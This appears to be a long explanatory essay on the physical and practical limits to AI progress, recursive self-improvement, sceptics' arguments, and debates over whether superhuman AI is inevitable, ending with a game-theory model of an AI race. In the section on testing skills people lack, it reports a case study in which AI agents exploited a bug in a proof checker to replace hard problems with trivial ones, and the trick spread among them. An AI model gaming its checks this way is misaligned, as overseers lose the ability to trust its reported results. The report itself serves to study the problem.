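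Moving the computers into orbit would keep their heat away from the Earth, but in a vacuum they could lose heat only by radiation. An ideal flat panel at 300 kelvin radiates about 920 watts per square metre from its two sides combined. A one-gigawatt data centre would need just over a square kilometre of panel, and more if sunlight fell on it. Zhu and Zhu add that the heat from the rocket launches must be subtracted from this saving.

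Heat limits how much power AI can use on Earth, but more efficient chips or software would still do more with each watt. AI's electricity use could grow about 200,000-fold from its early 2025 level before its heat alone warmed the planet by one degree. Strain on local grids and cooling water supplies, and carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, will cause problems long before that.

### From a margin to a forecast

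Even a deliberately pessimistic calculation leaves a large margin. If software never improves again, chips improve only by the factor of 200 that Ho and colleagues expect, and AI's share of electricity rises 100-fold with no increase in the world's supply, computation could still grow 20,000-fold. The third premise, that the outer bounds lie far above human ability, needs a margin of this kind, and it holds without nearly everything speculative in Forethought's estimate.

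The margin matters even if no single machine ever thinks better than a person. At the H100's efficiency, a gigawatt supports 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP a second, as much as 1.4 million brains by Carlsmith's central estimate. At the limit for present chip technology, the same power would match about 290 million brains. Running that many human-level minds would take software as efficient as the brain's, which may be very hard to create. But Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence requires a system to outperform tens of thousands of experts, and running many human-level minds at once might bring a system much closer to that.

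None of these estimates predicts when AI will reach a given level of capability. Carlsmith says his figures don't imply that human-level AI will arrive soon, and Forethought notes that progress could slow long before it reaches a physical limit. Forecasts based on practical limits have a poor record. In *The Transistor Cliff* (2023), Constantin observed that chips' arithmetic had become 90,000 times as fast in 20 years, while the main type of memory had become only 30 times as fast at supplying data. In her most pessimistic case, this gap would slow training enough to delay GPT-5 until 2040, but OpenAI released it in 2025. She had also listed ways around the problem, including stacked memory chips and algorithms that fetch data less often.

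A quantity of computation also does not translate into a quantity of ability. A 20,000-fold increase would let a program that tries every combination handle 14 more variables, while a program whose running time grows like n^3 could take inputs 27 times as large. Forethought's 23 orders of magnitude would allow 76 more variables in the first case and inputs 46 million times as large in the second. For language models, Constantin cites a 2020 finding that ten times the computation cuts the error in predicting text by about 11 percent, and says it is hard to tell what this means for a model's power. Over 23 orders of magnitude, the same rule would remove 93 percent of the error. The rule would almost certainly fail before then, because no reader, however intelligent, can predict everything that people write.

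## Measurements of AI progress and of what could slow it

How quickly AI approaches the physical limits depends on how fast hardware and algorithms improve and how fast spending grows. Researchers can measure all three rates and estimate when data, electricity or money might run short. Any of these practical limits could slow AI long before the physical ones do.

### How fast the inputs grow

Genewein and colleagues base their estimate of tenfold yearly growth in effective compute on trends from roughly the past decade. Their yearly growth factors for hardware (1.5) and spending (2.5) multiply to 3.75, which fits the roughly fourfold yearly growth in the compute used in the largest training runs. Because the factors multiply, effective compute keeps growing even if growth in one area stops.

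| What keeps improving | Growth in a year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 11.25 times | 180,000 times |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5 times | 1,850 times |
| Hardware and spending | 3.75 times | 740 times |
| Hardware alone | 1.5 times | 8 times |

To measure algorithmic efficiency, researchers choose a test score and work out how much computation each year's best method needs to reach it. For example, the computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network from 2012, has fallen by a factor of about three each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives three estimates for language models. The research group Epoch AI found that the computation needed halves every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a factor of 3, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed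 4.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives a lower figure. Patel and Han trained small models on different combinations of the publicly known training methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient, a combined factor of 44 in six years, or about 1.9 a year. However, their largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, and they point out that an experiment of this size cannot capture the main benefit of better models, which was to make much larger runs possible.

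Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took under 10^26 FLOP to train. Aguirre estimates that the leading models of early 2025 took about 10^26 FLOP, yet some of the 2026 models were more capable than any earlier model. Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capability. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since laboratories need it to test new algorithms.

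Much of the recent gain in capability comes from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In the second, it attempts tasks, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights a wider gap between two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had similar losses but scored 127 and 149.

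Progress in pretraining has sped up as well. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, analysed figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Log-perplexity, the form of loss OpenAI reported, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Measured progress in capability did not speed up nearly as much, and researchers disagree about why. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so the acceleration may be smaller for other kinds of text.

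Outsiders also see the results late. Kaplan's charts include three models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, notes that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

### Predicted ceilings that AI has passed

Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former physicist, had heard well-informed people confidently predict that language models were near a ceiling and would never do impressive work in physics. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), he recounts challenging AI companies to carry out a calculation from his old field, on the scattering of particles in a simplified theory that physicists use to develop their methods. Physicists calculate scattering as a series of increasingly fine corrections, numbered by "loops", and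 each extra loop takes far more work. Von Hippel chose the problem because researchers knew in principle how to do it but the computation seemed out of reach. Claude completed the nine-loop calculation about a month after his challenge.

Benchmarks used to provide upper bounds on AI capability, because when a model failed one, its developer could argue that the model lacked the skills the benchmark measured. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that researchers kept building harder benchmarks and that models were starting to exhaust those too by early 2026. One was METR's time-horizon suite, which measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's best model in March 2024 could do software tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later the figure was an hour and a half, and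 a year after that it was 12 hours, a 180-fold rise in two years. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, close to the longest that METR could measure without new tasks.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress continues and is getting harder to measure.

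People are more likely to publicise a claimed limit that AI has passed than one that still holds, so these cases are a biased sample. They are good evidence that nobody has been able to predict where the limit for language models lies, but much weaker evidence that there isn't one.

### Data

Language models have been growing faster than the supply of new text worth training them on. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust the high-quality text later this decade. Patel and Han's result makes this more worrying. Most of the efficiency gains they measured came from better data, and developers cannot keep improving a fixed collection of text forever.

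People can learn from much less text than public collections contain. Someone who read 250 words a minute for ten hours a day would get through about 1.6 billion words in 30 years. Public text collections contain up to three trillion tokens, well over 1,000 times as much. *But won't we run out of data* argues from this that a data shortage would delay developers only until they found more efficient methods. The comparison does show that such methods are possible, though evolution may have supplied some of what a child seems to learn quickly. It doesn't show when developers might find them.

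Developers can also train models on material the models write themselves. A model trained repeatedly on its own raw output stops improving and may get worse, but the approach works much better when something improves or filters the output first. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go this way. Its network suggested moves, a search through possible continuations found better ones, and the network learned from those. In mathematics a proof checker can filter the output, and in programming tests can. There is no equally easy way to check a choice of research topic or a legal strategy, so a data shortage would probably slow progress most in work of that kind.

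### Electricity

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). In November 2026, the International Energy Agency projected that they would use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that AI facilities account for about three-quarters of the increase, and that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can support.

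The projection implies that electricity will hold back the growth of computation. AI facilities would gain about 390 terawatt-hours. If they used 100 in 2025, their consumption would grow by a factor of about 1.37 a year. *But won't we run out of data* puts the yearly improvement in the energy efficiency of leading AI hardware at 40 percent. Computation could then grow by

1.37 × 1.4 ≈ 1.9

times a year, about half the recent rate. Threefold gains from algorithms would bring the growth in effective compute to nearly sixfold a year, which is slower than tenfold but still adds up to a factor of about 6,000 in five years.

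Some companies are building their own power stations, which avoids the wait for a grid connection, but turbines and transformers are in short supply too. Developers can also put data centres wherever there is spare power, because training doesn't have to happen near users.

### Money

Spending on AI is growing 2.5-fold a year, but that growth has to slow sharply within a few years, even if everything goes well for the companies. Investors put hundreds of billions of dollars a year into AI. If the figure were $500 billion and kept growing at that rate, it would reach $122 trillion in six years, roughly the output of the world economy today.

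How soon it falls depends on what AI earns. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November, that revenue was 17 billion dollars in the third quarter, 12 times as much as a year earlier. Quarterly growth had slowed from about 144 percent to 47 percent, and an operating profit had turned into a loss of 567 million dollars. The company blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. It had also committed to spend about 895 billion dollars in the future. Revenue would take 13 years to add up to that much at 17 billion a quarter, but less than two years if it kept growing by 47 percent a quarter.

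In the "AI winters" of the 1970s to 1990s, governments cut funding for AI research because it had produced little. *But won't we run out of data* considers a repeat unlikely because AI companies now have paying customers and private investors. But private investors can also lose patience, and a company with financial commitments many times its income would be at serious risk if they did. Even so, the table above suggests that effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year if spending stayed flat, and existing algorithms would remain known even if funding collapsed.

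### Memory and chip packaging

A processor has to fetch numbers from memory before it can work on them. Nvidia's H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second but fetches about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes in that time, so it sits partly idle unless it performs around 300 operations on each byte. Generating text for one user takes only one or two operations per byte, which leaves more than 99 percent of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused. Engineers therefore process hundreds of users' requests together, so that the chip uses each number many times before it fetches the next. A similar problem arises between chips, because a large training run has to pass results among thousands of them.

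Faster access to memory requires packaging, the step that joins a processor and stacks of memory into a single unit. The International Energy Agency lists packaging and memory among the shortages limiting data centres. New factories take years to build, so these shortages could hold back growth for several years at a time. But high prices encourage companies to build more factories, and algorithms that move less data need less of this equipment.

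### The pace of physical experiments

An AI system can propose a drug in seconds, but someone still has to test whether it works. Suppose that developing a drug takes ten years, six of which are spent waiting for trial results. A superintelligence that finished the rest instantly would cut the total to six years. It might do better by choosing more promising drugs or running more trials at once, but it could not learn the effects of five years of treatment in a week without a very accurate simulation of the body.

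Slow experiments are less of a constraint on AI software research, because its experiments run on computers. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls it quite plausible that AI would far surpass human experts soon after it automated AI research, and finds no bottleneck clearly strong enough to prevent this. Almost nobody has studied how long such systems would then take to develop a particular physical technology. The only public attempt Epoch AI found is by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plentiful robot labour and concluded that the system could double in size within weeks. Slow experiments may therefore limit what a superintelligence could do in the world more than they limit people's ability to build one.

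### Testing skills that people lack

Training needs a measure of success, which for many tasks is human judgement. Once a system is better than its human judges, they can no longer reliably tell a brilliant answer from a plausible mistake. Automated scoring is faster, but a capable system may find flaws in it. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread through the group, although some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott.

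If scores stop tracking real ability, training may stop improving it. Developers can get around this by having systems compete, since a chess game needs no human judge to decide the winner, or by setting tasks with results that anyone can check. A sound proof checker can verify a proof that no person would have found, so AI can go far beyond people in mathematics without hitting this limit. AI could also write new tests for AI, but it is not yet good at this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design evaluations for its researchers and that the staff found none of the evaluations useful.

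### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner of the DeepMind group suspects that present systems can only recombine concepts that people have already formed. For example, language models learn the concept of force from the writing of physicists, who extracted it from experience of the physical world. Lerchner argues that computation alone cannot discover a basic concept, because a being with experiences must first connect symbols to reality.

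Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment in which developers train a modern model on as much text as today's models get, but all the science in it dates from before Newton. The researchers think it highly improbable that the model could work out general relativity without calculus or the idea of electromagnetism. If they are right, AI's rapid progress on tests may reflect its mastery of human knowledge, and could slow when AI reaches the edge of that knowledge.

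The thought experiment would be stronger evidence if the imaginary model had the centuries of experiments that a whole society needed to reach general relativity. No single person before Newton could have reached the theory either. The proofs that AI produced in 2026 don't settle the matter, because people had posed the questions and defined the terms. Lerchner's stronger claim, that discovery requires a being with experiences, depends on a disputed view of the mind, and no experiment has tested it.

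Even if the barrier is real, it may limit individual systems more than large groups. Millions of fast copies of a system limited to human concepts might still outperform any human organisation at most tasks. Systems that learn by acting in the world, through robots or laboratory equipment, might also form their own concepts, though only as fast as experiments allow.

### Research gets harder

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that maintaining this pace took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares this to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. Drug research shows the same pattern. A billion dollars, adjusted for inflation, produced more than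 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s.

If advances in AI become harder to find, keeping up the present pace will take more and more researchers. Training people takes years, but a company can copy a program within hours. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a fixed budget will be enough to run 18 times as many artificial researchers after little more than a year. The semiconductor industry took 43 years to increase its research effort by that much. Thorstad replies that easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them, so artificial researchers would only reach the difficult ones sooner.

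### When self-improvement would accelerate

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Whether it accelerates or dies away depends on r, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency allows the same chips to run twice as many artificial researchers, but the next doubling also takes more work.

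1. To double efficiency once, total research effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before.
3. Twice as many researchers share that work, so the time it takes changes by a factor of 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

If r is 1.5, the factor is 2^(−1/3), or about 0.79, and each doubling takes 21 percent less time than the one before. If r is 0.7, the factor is about 1.35, and each doubling takes 35 percent longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

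| Doubling | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9.5 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| Third | 7.6 months | 12 months | 22 months |
| Fourth | 6 months | 12 months | 29 months |
| Fifth | 4.8 months | 12 months | 39 months |
| Total for ten doublings | 4.4 years | 10 years | 53 years |

With r at 1.5, the doubling times add up to less than five years however many doublings there are, so the formula gives infinite efficiency within five years. No real process could do that. Long before then, r would fall as ideas ran out, or the researchers would have to wait for experiments. The model shows only that progress would speed up at first. With r at 0.7, progress continues but slows, even though AI does all the work.

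Research can get harder while r stays above 1. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort grew 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. That is about 5 doublings of transistors per doubling of effort, so r ≈ 5. Bloom's example is therefore weak evidence that self-improvement would fizzle out, although chips need factories, which AI cannot copy as it can software.

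### Estimates of r

Davidson describes the usual method, which is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. The answer depends heavily on the figures one starts from. If research inputs quadruple every year, as the computation for the largest training runs has, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency gives

r = ln 3 / ln 4 ≈ 0.8

The higher estimate of sixfold gains gives 1.3, and Patel and Han's estimate of 1.9-fold gains gives about 0.5. If inputs grow only 2.5-fold a year, threefold gains give 1.2. Estimates above and below 1 are therefore easy to defend.

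Davidson adds that the usual method overestimates r. Part of the measured gain comes from making training runs larger, and would disappear if the stock of chips stopped growing. In his hypothetical example, a company measures a gain of about 3.3-fold, of which only 2.5-fold would remain at a fixed scale. He considers the effect small, but the numbers in his example would reduce an r of 1.2 to about 0.9. When r is slightly above 1, even a small correction could bring it below 1. He wants AI companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

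There is direct evidence that AI already speeds up AI research. *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80 percent of the new code that Anthropic merged. On a standard exercise in speeding up a small model's training code, Claude went from a 3-fold speedup in May 2025 to a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic's engineers were also merging eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, though the company concedes that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

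Speeding up one part of research has a limited effect on the whole. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't change, the whole becomes only ten times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering at OpenAI made overall progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, since laboratories also need ideas and computing time for experiments. These figures imply that engineering made up about 40 percent of the work, in which case even infinitely fast engineering would make overall progress only about 1.7 times as fast.

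*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes METR's study of AI progress at Anthropic, for which METR had wide access to the company's internal data. METR concluded that capability was advancing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck or steep fall in returns that would stop it. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

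Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The result shows that AI has added a good deal of research effort, but it doesn't determine r, which depends on how much more effort the next gain will take.

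### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad disputes the claim that machines will improve themselves until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that a period of fast growth isn't enough. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to the world's population and found that the population would become infinite in 2026. The curve had matched the past well, but growth slowed when families began to have fewer children. Thorstad argues that falling research productivity and bottlenecks would flatten the growth of machine intelligence in the same way.

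This is a strong argument against extrapolating a curve forever, but the case for superintelligence doesn't require endless growth. A few years of rapid growth followed by a plateau might be enough to meet Genewein and colleagues' definition, particularly if millions of copies can work together. Thorstad himself accepts that diminishing returns may do little to stop research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge.

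### The sceptics' best case

The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks that even a modest version of superintelligence is a long way off. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he writes that nobody knows how to build such a machine or whether it is possible, and that many key innovations are still missing. He regards recursive self-improvement as a story that futurists have told since the 1960s to avoid the technical details. Genewein and colleagues partly agree. They report a fairly broad consensus that present methods are not enough for AGI, and they list unsolved problems such as how a system can keep learning after its training ends.

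METR's tests of judgement are the best support for Newport's view. Reinforcement learning has worked well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. It is much harder to apply where success is vague or takes years to show, as in choosing a research direction. In METR's tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments and did poorly on open-ended work, such as designing evaluations. If good research depends on judgement, and more of the current training doesn't improve judgement, AI could become superb at solving well-defined problems but still need people to define them.

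There is some evidence that models' judgement is improving too. Anthropic took 129 research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent for the best model of April 2026. Anthropic chose moments when people had made mistakes, so this doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The rise between the two models is more informative, although Anthropic made both the models and the judge.

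Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different sceptical case in their essay on AI as a "normal technology". They expect AI to have effects as profound as those of the internet or the smartphone, but at a pace societies can adapt to. Companies have to reorganise their work before they benefit from a new technology, and people in dangerous or regulated jobs adopt it cautiously. This argument may well be right about the economy, where a powerful model can go unused for years. It is weaker for AI research, because the companies that build the models are also their most eager users and don't have to wait for anyone else to adopt them.

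Forecasters have tended to give distant dates as well. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked a panel in April and May when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, answered 2047. The milestone is demanding because a single occupation is enough to delay it. The panel also answered before AI produced the mathematical results of the autumn, and some members may now expect earlier dates. Their answers are still a useful corrective to forecasts made mostly by people at AI companies.

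### What a trend can show

AI capability lacks a good scale for measuring trends. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares the problem to measuring temperature. One more degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody can say whether going from 60 to 70 percent on a test is as large an improvement as going from 80 to 90. The same models may therefore seem to be improving quickly on one measure and levelling off on another, which makes both "exponential progress" and "hitting a wall" hard to establish.

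*When AI builds itself* reports that none of the capabilities Anthropic measures has begun to level off. It also describes a possible future in which progress stalls, either because judgement doesn't improve with scale or because chips and power run short.

A curve may bend too gently for anyone to notice until late. Many processes that begin exponentially later flatten into an S-curve, on which the growth rate is

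g × (1 − x/L)

where x is the present level, L is the ceiling and g is the growth rate at the start. Suppose that some measure of capability doubles every four months at first. When it has reached 10 percent of its ceiling, it still doubles about every 4.4 months, and no existing test could reliably detect the difference. About 13 months later it would be at half its ceiling, and 13 months after that at 90 percent.

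## Arguments over whether superhuman AI is inevitable

Computation and test scores keep rising only while people pay for the increases. Technological determinism is the view that physical constraints and incentives determine which technologies get built, whatever people choose, so someone will always pay. In 2019 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the *New York Times* that "technology happens because it is possible". Obsolete's *Human level AI is not inevitable* notes that he was deliberately paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb.

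Supporters of effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement, argue from the second law of thermodynamics that AGI is inevitable. The argument fails because the second law means only that total entropy cannot fall, which would also be true in a world where nobody ever built AGI.

### Bostrom's completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, offered a more careful claim, the technological completion conjecture, which holds that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He argues that neglected research gets easier as instruments and general understanding improve, until even a tiny effort is enough or people reach the same capability by another route. By this reasoning, funding decisions can hasten or delay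 a capability but can't prevent it.

Bostrom, a philosopher, gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult for people ever to achieve. Or people might never develop the only technology that provides it, even though they could and research in general continues. Lasting restraint over superintelligence could be an example of the second. The conjecture does not apply if research effectively stops, for instance after a catastrophe.

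Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, points out that the conjecture cannot be true of every possible machine. The number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts, while the available matter and time are finite, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. He finds this objection uninteresting and cares instead about whether an advanced civilisation could achieve any significant capability if it, or a small group within it, wanted to. On that reading, a society that knew how to build a superintelligence but never did would still satisfy the conjecture. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability does not determine whether or how people will use it.

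The conjecture also includes no deadline. One of Sandberg's examples is the mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage designed in the 1820s. Engineers had mostly built it by 1991, although workshops in Babbage's day could probably have made the parts accurately enough. A similar 170-year delay in developing superintelligence would be consistent with the conjecture, but it would also be a complete success for anyone alive today who wanted to prevent superintelligence.

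### Mechanize's argument

Barnett and colleagues make a much stronger claim, which covers the order in which technologies arrive and roughly when. Their argument has six steps.

1. Every technology depends on earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope before learning to grind lenses, so inventions come in a roughly fixed order that people discover and do not choose.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon makes the invention. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. The computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.
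3. Societies with similar problems settle on the same efficient solutions. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency and professional armies.
4. If a technology brings quick, overwhelming advantages and has no good substitute, bans can only delay it.
5. AI is such a technology, because machines can in principle do any task, and machines that need no people will outcompete those that assist them. A robotic arm that helps a cleaner still needs a cleaner in every room, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms on their own.
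6. Full automation will therefore come, and people can only choose whether to hasten it.

Mechanize exists to automate work, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. The company gains if readers believe that resistance is pointless, which is a reason to check the argument closely. The essay's conclusion is also about jobs, all of which could be automated by machines no better than people. The argument therefore applies to superintelligence only if the same incentives keep rewarding improvement beyond the human level, which they probably would.

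The second step is weaker than it seems. If Hall had given up, Héroult would still have found the process, so neither man was necessary. But both wanted cheap aluminium, and nobody was trying to stop them. Simultaneous discovery shows that individual inventors are replaceable, but it is weak evidence about what happens when every potential inventor faces the same ban. Lists of inventions are also a biased sample, because they leave out everything people could have invented but did not.

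### Drago's reply

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago answers Mechanize point by point. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born whether they will be saved. Drago has a commercial interest too, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI that works on behalf of individual users, and he wants talented engineers to build such tools.

Drago cites the wheel as evidence against the idea of a single efficient path. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys and built paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, but had no carts. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago replies that a wheelbarrow doesn't need one, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. Builders also lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two millennia. These cases are evidence against a fixed order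 of invention, but weaker evidence against the claim that superhuman AI is inevitable, because a determinist can answer that societies which pass over a useful invention eventually meet rivals that have adopted it.

Drago's main example of steering is renewable energy, which became competitive after governments and investors supported it while it cost more than fossil fuels. But Barnett and colleagues had already conceded that people can choose among energy sources, since one can replace another. The example therefore helps Drago only if AI that assists people can do nearly everything that AI working without them can. He thinks it might, partly because assistants have more potential customers, and companies that serve more customers may improve their products faster. The robots in step 5 suggest that the gap between the two kinds of AI will widen as machines improve, since a system can't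 work faster than a person who has to approve each step.

His best objection is that Mechanize's theory is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can call a technology's advantages decisive if it spreads and not decisive if people give it up. To test the theory, someone would have to judge a technology's advantages before knowing whether it spread.

He also asks why a company would recruit people to bring about something inevitable. This is less convincing, because Barnett and colleagues accept that people can change the date. But the date and manner of arrival may matter a great deal. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described "technodeterminist", compares the countries that left the British Empire. Britain was bound to lose them all, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while Indian independence displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands.

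### The effort that superhuman AI needs

Aguirre argues that superhuman AI is not inevitable, because the only known way to make powerful general AI is through enormous computations, which are so hard and expensive that "there is a sense in which not doing them is easy". In "The choice before us", the closing chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he calls inevitability "a choice masquerading as fate". Sandberg's review of past bans gives this argument some support, since bans worked better when the technology needed large, expensive and visible infrastructure. But better algorithms reduce the computation needed, and Aguirre acknowledges that this could eventually make limits on computation useless.

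He also disputes the incentive to race. States race because they expect superintelligence to give them power, but he argues that they could not control it, so it would take power from whoever built it. A government that believed this would have no reason to race, even if its rivals were racing. But companies might still earn large profits from each weaker system built before superintelligence, and each company would have to judge which system was the last safe one.

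Aguirre accepts that competition makes it very difficult for any party to stop alone. The choice he describes is one for governments to make together.

### Competition as a selector

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a middle position called military–economic adaptationism. People make real choices about technology, but economic and military competition determines which of those choices last. States that adopt more productive or more powerful technologies grow stronger, and the others copy them, fall under their influence or disappear. Whether technology looks determined therefore depends partly on scale. A historian who compares whole continents over centuries will find convergence, even though the history of one invention over ten years includes arguments, accidents and alternatives.

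The blog essay *On Inevitability* first applies similar reasoning to AI. The argument is that machines need only electricity, whereas a human needs an entire biosphere, so in the long run "smart, fast, and cheap will outcompete dumb, slow, and expensive". The essay then questions this conclusion.

On Dafoe's account, determinism is only as strong as the competition that produces it. A company that refuses to use a cheaper process will lose customers to its rivals, unless the law forbids the process to all of them. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar objection to Mechanize. He says that humanity is not very coordinated now, but that this can change, and that a civilisation able to act deliberately could choose which technologies to develop. A critic replied that such a change might take centuries, while the problem may arrive within decades. Stopping one technology would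 require much less coordination, though, because only the few states able to build it would have to agree, and only on that one issue.

### A race between two states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to find out when such states would want to agree. Two of its authors, including Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. In the paper's model, two states each decide whether to race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence. The paper bases that figure on surveys of experts, which it warns are very uncertain.

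A safe win is worth 1. In the harshest version, the loser gets 0. A loss of control costs both states C, so C = 3 means that the disaster is three times as bad as winning is good. Equally capable states win half the time each if they make the same choice. With the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that the group examine, a state that races alone wins about 82 percent of the time, so its expected payoff is

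0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

which is 0.57 when C is 1 and 0.33 when C is 3. The table gives the payoff to one of the two states in every case.

| What the states do | Payoff if C = 1 | Payoff if C = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 |
| It pauses and its rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 |

When C is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whether its rival pauses (0.57 against 0.50) or races (0.28 against 0.06). Both therefore race and get 0.28 each, although each would get 0.50 if both paused. Each state is free to pause, but neither can bring about a mutual pause on its own.

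When C is 3, the game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a deer only if they all cooperate but can each catch a hare alone. Each state now does best to pause if its rival pauses, but still to race if its rival races. A joint pause or a race is stable once both states expect it. For equal rivals, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when C passes about 1.6. When C is above about 8.9, pausing is better whatever the rival does.

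The technology is the same in both columns of the table, and only the harm from losing control differs. In practice, governments will act on how large they believe that harm to be. If winning also brings a smaller advantage, so that the loser still gets 0.3, the game becomes a stag hunt once C reaches only about 0.8.

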